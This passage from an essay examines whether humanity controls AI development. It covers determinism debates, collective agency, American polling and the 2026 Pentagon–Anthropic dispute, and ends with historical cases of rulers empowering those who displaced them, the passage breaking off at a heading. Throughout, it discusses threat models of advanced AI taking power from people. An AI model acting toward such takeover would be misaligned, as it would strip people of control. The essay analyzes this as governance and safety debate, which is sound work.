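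Whichever explanation is right, the case counts against the claim that societies develop the same technologies in the same order and the same way. People invented the wheel more than once, but they began using it for transport thousands of years apart, and in Mexico that use came with the Spanish. But the case does not show that the Aztecs chose to do without carts. If they lacked suitable animals, local conditions determined the outcome, much as a determinist would expect, even though the outcome differed from that in other places. Critics of determinism tend to move from the claim that history could have gone differently to the claim that people could have decided to make it go differently, but geography and luck can make an outcome uncertain without giving anybody control over it.

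Mexico did get carts in the end, which gives determinists some support, although nobody thinks the Spanish won because they had them. In *Human agency at stake*, on LessWrong, senyakk reads such delays as evidence for determinism. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed Europe much more, partly because an alphabet needs so few characters. To senyakk, people's return to the idea shows how useful it was. Cornelis Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but navies did not fight with submarines until well over a century later, when other technology had begun to catch up. On this view, how long a society goes without a better technology depends on circumstances, but societies eventually converge on it.

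Drago answers that a prediction with no time limit cannot be proved wrong, because its defenders can say "not yet" about every unused invention. senyakk also concedes far more than Mechanize's founders do, holding that automation is inevitable, short of a worldwide catastrophe, but that people can still choose where, how fast and for whose benefit they use it. Anyone who could really make those choices would have much of the control that the objection to conquest analogies depends on.

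### A narrower claim about advantage

Drago accuses the founders of changing their claim partway through. They first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the prerequisites exist. After discussing nuclear power and cloning, they say only that people cannot hold back technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. He calls this position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can decide after the fact that anything people failed to develop must not have been very advantageous.

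The charge goes a little too far, because somebody could judge a technology's advantages beforehand and then see whether people gave it up. But Barnett and colleagues do not do this, and their explanation of cloning does look like it was fitted afterward. The narrower claim is more plausible than the broad one, but it is no longer a law about technology in general. It depends on evidence about how large and how quick a particular technology's advantages are, and for whom.

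Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Solar and wind power long cost more than fossil fuels, but governments and investors who worried about the climate paid for them anyway. Manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it, and renewables now compete on cost. He wants people to do the same for AI by building tools that help workers instead of replacing them, very capable systems for narrow tasks, and models that each serve one person. His own company, Workshop Labs, works on such personal models, so he too has a financial interest in what he recommends.

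Dafoe is more doubtful about choosing between technological paths. He suspects that people overrate the influence of early decisions, because some paths were much more viable than others. To steer, someone has to find two paths that would both work and foresee where each leads. Finding even one is so hard that anyone who could do it reliably could build a great business on it. The switch to renewables also took decades, during which people kept burning coal and oil. Drago admits that AI may allow less time, since workers can pay for tools that keep them competitive only while they still have wages. His argument also relied on AI agents being unimpressive, as they were in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since.

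### How AI came to look inevitable

The belief that advanced AI must come is older than the technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to writing about the Singularity, a supposed point at which accelerating technology transforms human life beyond recognition. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, first asserted in print in 1983 that the Singularity was bound to happen. He said that nobody could yet predict the technical route to it, but that this did not matter. Ten years later he added that people had so much to gain by building superintelligent machines first that they would stop at nothing to do so.

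The inventor Ray Kurzweil then tried to strengthen the forecast by arguing that, although growth in any single technology levels off, each new technology takes over from the last, so progress as a whole continues exponentially. He extended the pattern back to the Big Bang and called the Singularity humanity's destiny. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, left out the cosmology in his 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*. Fisher and Severini think he still needed something to guarantee the result, and supplied it by writing about "technology" as a single thing with its own fate.

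Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, argue that technical expertise cannot settle the assumptions behind such forecasts. A forecaster has to assume that intelligence need not be biological, that very long trends are a good guide to the future, and that new ideas will keep outpacing the obstacles to further progress. AI has advanced so quickly since they wrote in January 2025 that doubts about whether it can become very capable look much weaker. But rapid progress does not prove inevitability. Drago's simpler explanation is that people are spending heavily on AI and are good at building it. He lists decisions that helped, such as Google's publication of the research behind today's language models and the donations that paid for OpenAI before anyone expected a profit. Other people might have made similar decisions a few years later, but that too is a claim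 about timing.

Fisher and Severini also observe that believing transformative AI is inevitable tends to make it so. A company that is sure somebody will build it has a strong reason to build it first, and its haste convinces others that somebody will. They conclude that if such AI does become inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. The incentives that Barnett and colleagues treat as fixed consist partly of what developers expect one another to do, and those expectations can change. But a single company that stopped believing in inevitability would still face rivals who believed in it, so changing one mind at a time may achieve little.

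### "Eventually" and "soon, in this form"

Barnett and colleagues make a fairly good case that full automation will come eventually. If AI that can do nearly any job is possible and gives its users a large advantage, somebody will probably build it unless civilization collapses or people maintain a worldwide ban indefinitely. It therefore seems doubtful that people can permanently control whether such AI exists, as Grace acknowledged.

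The founders' case that automation must come soon is much weaker. They accept that barriers can delay a technology, and the only choice they leave open is whether to speed automation up. They can consistently work to speed up something that would happen anyway, though Drago compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and also wrote a pamphlet to start one. But one of their reasons is that earlier automation could bring medical cures to people alive now. That reason makes sense only if the date is still open and a few years matter a great deal, in which case the date matters just as much to people who fear the result.

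The example of the cleaning robots supports one prediction about the form AI takes, that machines will replace workers wherever that is cheaper than assisting them. It does not bear on how thoroughly developers test a model, when they hold one back, or who owns it. Competition may discourage costly safeguards, but Dafoe points out that companies already have to make their assistants reasonably safe and obedient to sell them. Zimmerman (2026), a technology founder writing in *Palladium Magazine*, likewise grants that technology has an internal logic but argues that its purposes come from the people who make it.

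In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on LessWrong, Kulveit objects that the founders treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. He sees a trend toward people acting together with shared intentions, and thinks a civilization that could do this could choose which technologies to develop. But he concedes that humanity is not very coordinated today. For now, any choice about when advanced AI arrives and what form it takes belongs to the companies and governments able to make that choice.

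## Who the word “humanity” refers to

The companies and governments that can choose when and how advanced AI arrives consist of people, so it seems natural to say that humanity has the choice. "Humanity controls the development of AI" can mean two things. The first is scattered control, in which some human makes each decision that matters. For example, an engineer starts a training run, an executive approves the budget, and an official licenses a shipment of chips. The second is joint control, in which humans can reach a decision together and carry it out.

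People can have scattered control, where each controls a part of something, without having joint control of the whole. Every driver in a traffic jam can steer and brake, but the drivers can't decide together to end the jam. Similarly, even if each decision about AI is made by some human, it doesn't follow that any person or group makes all of them. The objection to the argument from human control is that it confuses the two, because its evidence is about scattered control and its conclusion is about joint control.

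### Where the meaning changes

The argument is that humanity controls whether and how it develops AI. The usual evidence is that developers' names are public, that inspectors could find the data centers, and that a chief executive can postpone a model, but these facts are evidence of control scattered among different people.

The argument then claims that whoever sees a threat and controls its source will act. That is plausible for a person who smells gas in the kitchen and can reach the valve. But in an apartment building, one tenant may smell the gas while another has the key to the basement and a third worries about losing the heating. The claim doesn't apply to these tenants, because none of them both sees the threat and controls its source. It would apply to humanity only if humanity could do both as a single party.

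The conclusion that recognizing the AI threat will lead to action also depends on joint control, at least if "action" means preventing the threat. With scattered control, people can each act on the part they control, but somebody else may still build the AI.

People made every decision that led to the conquest of Mexico, from the shipbuilders to Cortés. If control scattered among many people counts as control by humanity, then humanity also controlled that conquest, even though this did not help the Aztecs.

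The slip is easy to make because so many people use "we" when they write about AI. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) examined two essays from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Amodei. Barkett found that "we" in both essays shifts between humanity and the writer's company without any signal to the reader. Altman writes, for example, that after thousands of years of discovery "we have figured out how to melt sand" and make it into chips that run AI. Here "we" means all of humanity across history, although particular companies and investors made the decisions that led to today's models. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors.

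This was a close reading of two texts, and Barkett acknowledges that it cannot show how readers understood them. People who want to restrain AI, including MIRI's researchers, write about "humanity" in much the same way. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, suspects technology leaders of something worse than loose wording. He thinks that when they say "we can't stop progress", they mean "you can't stop us". He offers little evidence of what they privately mean, but his version is clearer because it distinguishes the people who want to stop something from those who don't.

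### What a group needs in order to act

A defender of the argument could accept all this and insist that the argument refers to joint control throughout. The reasoning would then be consistent, but the defender would have to show that humanity can decide and act together.

In a 2011 book, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out what it takes to be a group agent, a collection of people organized so that they can form a decision and carry it out as one. Their examples include companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that List and Pettit think any agent needs beliefs, desires or preferences, and the capacity to process these and act on them. For a group, this means having a way to form a joint view, a way to act on it, and members who go along.

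Acting together once does not make people a group agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. None of them can or will attempt the rescue alone, so they form a human chain. Pettit counts this as a joint action but not as the work of a group agent. There is no answer to what the same group would have done on a hike if the child had been on a crumbling cliff, because the group has no procedure for making plans. A company or a club has such a procedure and can keep using it as members come and go.

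It is harder for humanity to act together on AI than it was for the strangers on the beach to act together. The strangers could all see the danger, wanted the same thing, and had an obvious plan, and anyone who started the chain could expect others to join. People disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, and a developer who stops cannot expect rivals to follow.

Even a vote of everyone alive might not give humanity a coherent view. Suppose three governments are considering a treaty to limit AI, and each will sign only if it believes both that AI is dangerous and that the treaty would work.

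| | Is AI dangerous? | Would the treaty work? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | Yes | No | No |
| Government B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both reasons for signing, yet votes against signing. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, and it can arise under roughly any procedure that bases the group's view on each question only on its members' views on that question. Functioning groups avoid it by checking each vote against earlier ones and reopening the discussion when they conflict, or by giving a committee that job. Their final view depends partly on the procedure, so no opinion poll could substitute for it.

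Pettit requires members to go along with the group, which means they must knowingly play their parts, though not necessarily willingly. A worker who takes a job to avoid starving is still part of the company. Pettit adds that a group with an authorized voice can make pledges, including pledges that depend on what others do. The US government and Anthropic can make such pledges, but nobody can make one on behalf of humanity.

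### Whether a crowd can have abilities

It may seem too strict to say that people can't do something together unless they are organized. If the staff of every AI company stayed home and nobody replaced them, frontier development would soon stall, so in that sense people could stop it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a group that is not an agent can have obligations. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, argues that such a group can have abilities, but that large ones, such as "humanity" or "carbon emitters", cannot have obligations. *Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that they can. It treats being able to act as being able to succeed by trying, which an unorganized collection of people can do. On its account, such a collection can have an obligation if each member has a duty to be ready to do their part and their readiness makes it likely enough that the whole group will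 act.

Both are mainly about duties, whereas the argument from human control is about what will happen. But they help to distinguish two senses of "can". In the weaker sense, people can stop AI if some combination of individual actions would stop it. In the stronger sense, they can stop it only if trying would probably succeed.

The thin sense is too weak to set people today apart from conquered peoples. If the tens of thousands of local warriors who joined Cortés had fought him instead, his few hundred Spaniards would almost certainly have lost, but rivalries among the peoples of Mexico made that unlikely. Only the thicker sense could support a prediction, and whether people have that kind of ability depends on who is ready to act and what power they hold.

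### Who holds which power

Power over AI is divided among several groups, and each has something that the others lack.

- *Company leaders* can delay a model, add safeguards or turn a customer away. They have no authority over their rivals.
- *Staff* can resign or refuse a task. They can also speak out together, as more than a thousand did in the summer of 2026.
- *Investors and business partners* pay for the compute. They can make it very expensive for a company to slow down.
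- *Chip suppliers*, above all Nvidia, sell to many competing developers, so they could slow much of the field at once. They would lose sales by doing it.
- *The US government* can restrict chip sales and regulate, punish or buy from American companies. It cannot give orders to Chinese ones.
- *The Chinese government* has power over developers in China. What American officials expect it to do also affects how much restraint they think they can afford.
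- *The public* can vote, protest, and oppose data centers in their area.

People with formal authority do not always prevail. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to make AI benefit humanity, and its nonprofit board kept control when it added a business that could take investment. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candor. O'Sullivan recounts that employees threatened to leave en masse, and that Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft was OpenAI's main funder but had no formal control over the board. Altman returned, and directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

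O'Sullivan concludes that profit had been the real motive all along. The events don't establish this, since some employees may have thought the board had made a bad decision. Pettit's account offers a less cynical explanation. The board had a procedure and was authorized to speak for the organization, but the organization's members did not go along.

### Public opinion and policy

Americans have more influence over frontier AI than most people do, because many of the leading companies are in the United States and Americans elect the government that regulates them. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted between September 24 and 28, 2026. Of these, 64 percent thought that AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too quickly", as did 54 percent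 of Republicans. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points, so the overall majority is very unlikely to be the result of chance in who was interviewed.

Government policy did not match this opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump had resisted a slowdown, even though some leaders of frontier AI companies were asking for one, because he feared it would give China an advantage. It also reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

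Voters turn their opinions into decisions mainly through elections, but on AI they had no obvious party to choose, even if they knew they wanted slower development. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job.

The poll is weaker evidence than it first appears that the public is being denied what it wants. A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law to slow it, and most respondents also rated economic growth as highly important. Respondents may also have different fears. A Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he might oppose a remedy designed for runaway superintelligence. Elected officials also have some reason to depart from the polls when they think a rival power is close behind.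 Policy may follow opinion later, but in autumn 2026 a clear majority in the country with perhaps the most power over AI had a view about its pace and no working way to act on it. American adults are also only about 3 percent of the people who would have to live with the result.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute between a company and the government over military use of AI showed that neither had firm control of the technology. If either did, the public's weakness might matter little.

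The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute began. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

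On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised these concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for vendors whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

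Hegseth had made the designation under two different laws, and the courts disagreed about it. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She observed that a threat to commandeer the company's services as essential to national security was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the two judges in the majority had called such AI "a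 fundamental black box" at a hearing in May.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's side has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vendor supplying essential military technology while reserving control over its lawful uses. Someone who thinks elected governments should make military decisions could agree with him and still think the punishment excessive. Lin herself held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

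Anthropic had the power to refuse, though it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. But its restrictions existed only in a contract. Once the Pentagon had the model, the company had no technical means of enforcing those restrictions and could not directly see how the department was using Claude. It also could not stop the Pentagon from turning to vendors with fewer scruples. The government could punish Anthropic but had not made it give in, and a single judge could strike down part of the punishment.

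Many other people tried to influence the outcome, though only three judges could vote on it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges, and a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists.

All of this concerned how the military may use a model, so it is only indirect evidence about whether anyone could stop companies from building more capable ones. The government's threat to make a company remove safeguards is also evidence of how much power a state can have over companies. With suitable laws, a state could use that power to require safeguards.

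### Creating a group that can decide

The best reply to the charge of equivocation relies on this possibility. Humanity may not be a group agent today, but people often create group agents. Unorganized patients could never test every new medicine, so countries set up regulators that judge each one and can keep it off the market. Governments can sign a treaty that creates a body with a voting rule and inspectors, and agree to abide by its findings. In both cases, people who had only scattered control created an organization that could decide and act.

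Meeting Pettit's conditions looks less hopeless than uniting the human race. Members don't have to be willing, so a regulator can use fines and licenses when they won't cooperate voluntarily. The group also doesn't need to include everyone. To set the pace of frontier AI, it would need the compliance of the frontier companies, their chip suppliers, and the American and Chinese governments, at least while few others can build such systems. Governments can make conditional pledges, so each could promise to restrain its companies for as long as the other did the same.

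States are already group agents, and a few of them could found a new one without waiting for humanity to agree. This answers the objection that people would already have to be organized in order to organize themselves. But it depends on rival governments wanting such a body and trusting it, and their rivalry is a large part of the problem.

Timing is a harder problem. The strangers on the beach could set up a lifeguard service to protect later swimmers, but it would come too late for a child who was already drowning. People have often created regulators after a disaster showed the need for them. If advanced AI could take power quickly and keep it, people would have to create a regulator for it beforehand.

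A new body might also fail when it first tried to use its authority, as OpenAI's board did. The most powerful members of a treaty organization could ignore it even if it had inspectors and a voting rule.

People also disagree about who should be in charge. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos on AI. MIRI calls for an international halt or strict regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen trusts entrepreneurs and markets and regards regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of present systems, wants the communities that a technology affects to help shape it and to be able to refuse it. Andreessen would see a governing body that satisfied MIRI as an enemy of progress, and the institute might see it as another group of distant experts.

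These difficulties make it uncertain whether anyone will create a suitable group in time. But the reply requires only that this be possible, and the difficulties don't rule it out.

### Whether the contrast with conquest survives

The charge of equivocation defeats the argument in its usual form. A list of data centers and chief executives does not support the prediction that humanity will act once it recognizes a threat, because humanity is not yet an agent that can recognize threats or act on them. A defender can say instead that people could organize to control AI, but this supports only the weaker conclusion that recognition could lead to prevention if the right people organized in time.

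This weakens the contrast with conquered peoples but doesn't eliminate it. If everyone whom advanced AI might displace cooperated perfectly, nobody would build it, whereas even perfect cooperation among the peoples of Mexico would not have kept Spain from sending more ships. People today lack organization, but people have managed to create it before. The Aztecs lacked both organization and any access to the shipyards.

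Another difference supports the argument. If AI systems took power from everybody, that would include the executives and officials who had allowed their development, whereas Spain's rulers did not risk losing their own power in Mexico. The people with the most control over AI therefore have a selfish reason to stop developing it if they come to believe the danger is real.

That reason disappears if advanced AI leaves its owners in charge and makes everyone else powerless. Kokotajlo's war between people with AI advisers and people without them could begin that way, and Drago fears a peaceful version, in which people depend on the goodwill of the rich. Executives and officials would then resemble the Spanish crown more than the Aztecs. Someone who can't vote in American elections and whose country has no frontier AI company or chip factory already has little more say over the data centers than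 the Aztecs had over the Spanish shipyards. For that person, the contrast with conquered peoples holds only if those who do have control are willing to use it on that person's behalf.

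## Societies that invited or created those who displaced them

Rulers in Egypt, Bengal and Hawaii bought, licensed or enriched the people who later took their power. They usually had sensible reasons, and in each place someone warned of the danger years beforehand. These cases fit badly with the first claim in the argument from human control, that conquered peoples had no hand in the rise of their conquerors. The claim does fit the Aztecs, who learned of Spain when Spaniards landed on their coast.

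### Soldiers bought and hired

The closest historical parallel to people creating those who displaced them comes from medieval Egypt. The Ayyubids, Saladin's family, ruled Egypt and much of Syria as a loose league of relatives who often fought one another. To fight these wars, they bought mamluks, enslaved soldiers who were mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. A master trained his mamluks from youth and could promote them to high command. He expected them to depend on him alone because they arrived without family or land.

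Lev (2023), in *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah*, follows the career of al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan who relied on them most. In 1230 the young prince was governing Egypt for his absent father, Sultan al-Kamil, and bought a large number of mamluks, 1,000 according to one chronicler and 400 according to another. His half-brother's mother wrote to the sultan that al-Salih was taking money from merchants and the treasury to pay for them, and that he meant to seize the country. Al-Kamil arrested several of his son's men, tried to get the money back, removed him from the succession and sent him beyond the Euphrates. She had warned effectively against an ambitious prince, but she did not raise the possibility that the soldiers might one day rule for themselves.

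Al-Salih later had his own reasons to doubt the loyalty of slave soldiers. Most of his mamluks deserted him during a campaign in Syria, and he spent seven months as a prisoner. Then, in 1240, mamluks who had belonged to a dead uncle helped depose his brother, the sultan of Egypt, and invited al-Salih to replace him. He jailed the conspirators who had given him the throne, handed their land grants to his own mamluks, and by 1241 had given them most of the senior commands. He also founded a new regiment, the Bahriyya.

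Lev finds it puzzling that the desertion did not deter al-Salih from buying mamluks. Later chroniclers attributed his policy to the treachery of his Kurdish troops, but Lev thinks this charge of treachery has little substance. Perhaps al-Salih trusted the alternatives even less. His relatives in Syria had mamluks too, and if he had stopped buying them, he would have faced those relatives with a weaker army.

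Al-Salih Ayyub died in November 1249, while Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. His son and heir, Turanshah, did see the mamluks as a danger. According to El-Merheb (2024), in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, after the Egyptian army captured Louis, Turanshah meant to make a quick deal with him and then purge his father's mamluks and senior commanders. He hid this plan poorly. One chronicler describes him drunk, slicing the tops off candles with his sword and promising to do the same to the Bahriyya. He had also broken a promise to give their leader the city of Alexandria, and dismissed Husam al-Din, the commander who had worked hardest to secure him the throne.

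In early May 1250, mamluks attacked Turanshah after a banquet. He fled to a wooden tower and, by one account, called to his commanders by name. None of them came. The killers later said they had struck before he could. He had recognized the threat only when the people he feared were already armed and camped around him, and his clumsy preparations gave them a reason to act first.

The change of power is usually dated to 1250, but it was messy. El-Merheb suspects that some of al-Salih's other commanders were in on the plot. They and the mamluks first gave the throne to his widow, Shajar al-Durr, and a decade of murders and feuds followed. Most of the Bahriyya fled Egypt in 1254, and one of them, Baybars, became sultan only in 1260. Lev doubts that the regiment was as decisive as its reputation, because the claim that it saved Egypt from the French rests on one chronicler who wanted to present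 the mamluks as al-Salih's true heirs. Still, sultans drawn from the mamluks and their descendants ruled Egypt until 1517. They displaced a ruling family rather than a people, though, and Egyptian farmers paid taxes to foreign soldiers both before and after.

A more famous story about hired soldiers deserves much less weight. Gildas, a British churchman writing in the late fifth or sixth century, says a "proud tyrant" invited Saxons to Britain to fight off raiders from the north, and that the Saxons complained about their supplies and then turned on their hosts. About two centuries later, the historian Bede named the tyrant as Vortigern and the Saxon leaders as Hengist and Horsa, and a ninth-century history added more episodes.

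Most scholars now regard Hengist and Horsa as mythical. Gildas was preaching against the sins of his own rulers, and a story about a foolish invitation suited his sermon. The Romans did hire Germanic soldiers, so a British leader may well have done the same, but archaeologists find that settlement continued for generations, which no single invitation would explain. The story of the invitation is a tradition about how Britain fell, and it adds almost nothing to the evidence from Egypt.

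### Bengal and the East India Company

London merchants, not Bengal, founded the East India Company in 1600. Bengal's rulers let it in because European traders paid in silver for Bengal's cloth and silk. In 1717 the Mughal emperor Farrukhsiyar, Bengal's overlord, confirmed the Company's right to trade there free of customs duties for a small fixed annual payment. Company officials then used their duty-free passes for private business, which cost the treasury revenue and undercut local merchants.

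The nawabs, governors who by then ruled Bengal more or less independently, understood the problem. According to a well-known story, Alivardi Khan, nawab from 1740 to 1756, compared the Europeans to bees. A ruler could enjoy their honey, but they would sting him to death if he disturbed the hive. He restricted how they fortified their settlements and otherwise left them to trade.

His grandson, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured Calcutta in June 1756 after the Company strengthened its fort there without permission. The Company sent Robert Clive from Madras with ships and soldiers to retake the town. Siraj also feared an attack by the Afghans, who had just sacked Delhi, and in February 1757 he signed a treaty that restored the Company's privileges and let it fortify Calcutta.

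Four months later Clive fought the nawab at Plassey. Clive had about 3,100 men, roughly two-thirds of them Indian, against an army of some 50,000. Much of that army stood still. Mir Jafar, one of its commanders, had secretly agreed to take the throne with the Company's help, and Bengal's most powerful bankers were in the plot. The plotters seem to have thought they were using the Company to get rid of a nawab they disliked. Mir Jafar became nawab but owed the Company more than he could pay, and in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim.

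Mir Qasim understood his position, so he moved his capital farther from Calcutta and trained a new army on European lines. In 1763 he abolished internal customs duties for everybody, which made the Company's exemption worthless. This ingenious measure might have worked a generation earlier, but by 1763 the Company had an army in Bengal and was willing to fight for its advantage. It defeated Mir Qasim, and in October 1764 it defeated him again at Buxar, along with his allies, the emperor and the ruler of neighboring Awadh.

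In August 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's revenue, in exchange for an annual tribute. From then on, Bengal's taxpayers paid for the army that kept the Company in power.

### Hawaii and the sugar treaty

The Hawaiian Kingdom wanted better access to the American sugar market. Its sugar planters, many of them Americans or the children of American missionaries, had long paid heavy duties to sell there. King Kalākaua went to Washington in 1874 to win support for a treaty, which the two countries concluded the next year. From September 1876, Hawaiian sugar entered the United States duty-free. In return, Hawaii promised not to cede or lease any of its land to another foreign power.

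Many Hawaiians had opposed such a treaty because they feared it would lead to the loss of territory or independence. The benefits came first, as Americans invested heavily in plantations and sugar exports grew roughly tenfold by 1890. That money also strengthened a group of planters, lawyers and merchants who resented the king's power and spending.

In July 1887 this group forced Kalākaua to sign a new constitution. The Honolulu Rifles, a volunteer militia that formally served the kingdom, gave them armed support. The constitution moved most of the king's powers to a cabinet he could not dismiss. It also set property requirements that kept most Hawaiians from voting for the upper house, and let American and European residents vote without becoming citizens. Later that year the kingdom gave the United States exclusive use of Pearl Harbor to extend the trade treaty, the kind of concession the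 treaty's opponents had feared.

In 1890 Congress removed the duty on sugar from every country and paid American growers a subsidy instead. Hawaii lost its advantage, which gave some planters a new reason to want annexation. In January 1893 Queen Liliʻuokalani, Kalākaua's sister and successor, tried to restore the crown's authority with a new constitution. The cruiser *Boston* then landed 162 American sailors and marines, and the next day thirteen men calling themselves the Committee of Safety, six of them born in Hawaii, declared the end of the monarchy.

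The queen had nearly 500 troops, more than the militia had. She yielded under protest because she did not want a battle with the United States and hoped its government would reinstate her. President Grover Cleveland withdrew the annexation treaty and condemned the overthrow, but he did not restore her, and the United States annexed Hawaii in 1898.

Whether anyone had a good chance to stop is less clear in Hawaii than in Egypt. Kalākaua could have declined the treaty, though Hawaii would have lost a lot of trade. Declining would have denied the planters much of their wealth, but the American navy would still have been in the Pacific.

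### Tlaxcala's choice

Kokotajlo's main example is the small force that Cortés led. Some people in Mexico decided whether it would survive, although nobody there had helped to create it. Tlaxcala was an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded, fought for generations and cut off from trade in goods such as salt and cotton. In September 1519 its army fought the Spaniards hard for about two weeks. Its leaders then allied with them, against the advice of Xicotencatl the Younger, the general who had led much of the fighting.

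The Tlaxcalans had another chance to reconsider their alliance with Cortés in the summer of 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. The survivors, many of them wounded, retreated to Tlaxcala. Aztec envoys also came, to propose an alliance against the Spaniards. Xicotencatl wanted to accept. The other leaders refused, though they could very probably have destroyed the expedition within days. Tlaxcala then supplied warriors, porters and food for the siege that ended the Aztec empire. Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged before the siege ended.

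Tlaxcala had reason to side with the Spaniards, because the Aztecs were a known enemy and the Spaniards were few. After helping to conquer the Aztecs, Tlaxcala kept its own government under the Spanish crown and won privileges that other towns lacked, including the title of city in 1535. But its people also became subjects of a king across the ocean, and great numbers of them died from European diseases.

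The peoples of central Mexico could no more act as a single group than humanity can now, so they never decided collectively to let Cortés in. The people who could most easily have stopped the Spaniards also had the least reason to save the Aztecs.

### Japan closes its ports

Japan is the best case of a society that recognized the danger and acted effectively. Portuguese merchants arrived in 1543, bringing firearms and a profitable trade in Chinese silk, and Catholic missionaries followed. Local lords welcomed both, and by the early 1600s Japan had perhaps 300,000 Christians. Its rulers had seen Spain take the Philippines, and they came to suspect that missionaries prepared the way for conquest. They also feared that Christian subjects would obey a foreign authority, and that lords in the southwest would use foreign trade to arm themselves.

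The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who had won control of all of Japan after 1600, banned Christianity in 1614. Between 1633 and 1639 they issued edicts that forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and finally expelled the Portuguese. When Portuguese envoys came back in 1640 to ask for trade, the shogunate executed 61 of the envoys and crew.

The shogunate still allowed some foreign contact. Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki, and some lords dealt with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu to the north. From 1641 Dutch merchants lived on Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbor, and reported regularly on events abroad. The shogunate thus kept much of the benefit of foreign trade while controlling who came and where they stayed.

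This was possible partly because one government could give orders to the whole country and enforce them with a large army. Japan was also a group of islands so far from Europe that no European state could send more than a modest force. The Europeans were rivals, so the Dutch were happy to take over Portuguese business and even fired on a castle held by largely Christian rebels in 1638. Most importantly, the policy served the shogun's immediate interests, because it kept wealth and weapons from the lords most likely to challenge him. It mostly harmed other people, including the thousands of Christians whom the authorities killed.

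The restrictions lasted for more than two centuries and ended because Japan's defenses had not kept up with changes abroad. The shogunate knew that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. The Dutch king advised it in 1844 to open the country, and the Dutch later warned that an American expedition was coming. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and returned with a larger squadron the next year. In March 1854 the shogunate agreed to open two ports. It had recognized the danger but could no longer keep foreign ships out by force, and it fell in the civil conflict that followed.

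The policy may look more successful than it was, because nobody can show that Spain or Portugal could have conquered Japan. The case does show that a government can give up part of a valuable exchange for generations when it controls the points of entry and benefits at home from the restriction. Japan also escaped colonization after 1854, but in large part because its new rulers quickly adopted foreign technology.

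### Why rulers passed up their chances

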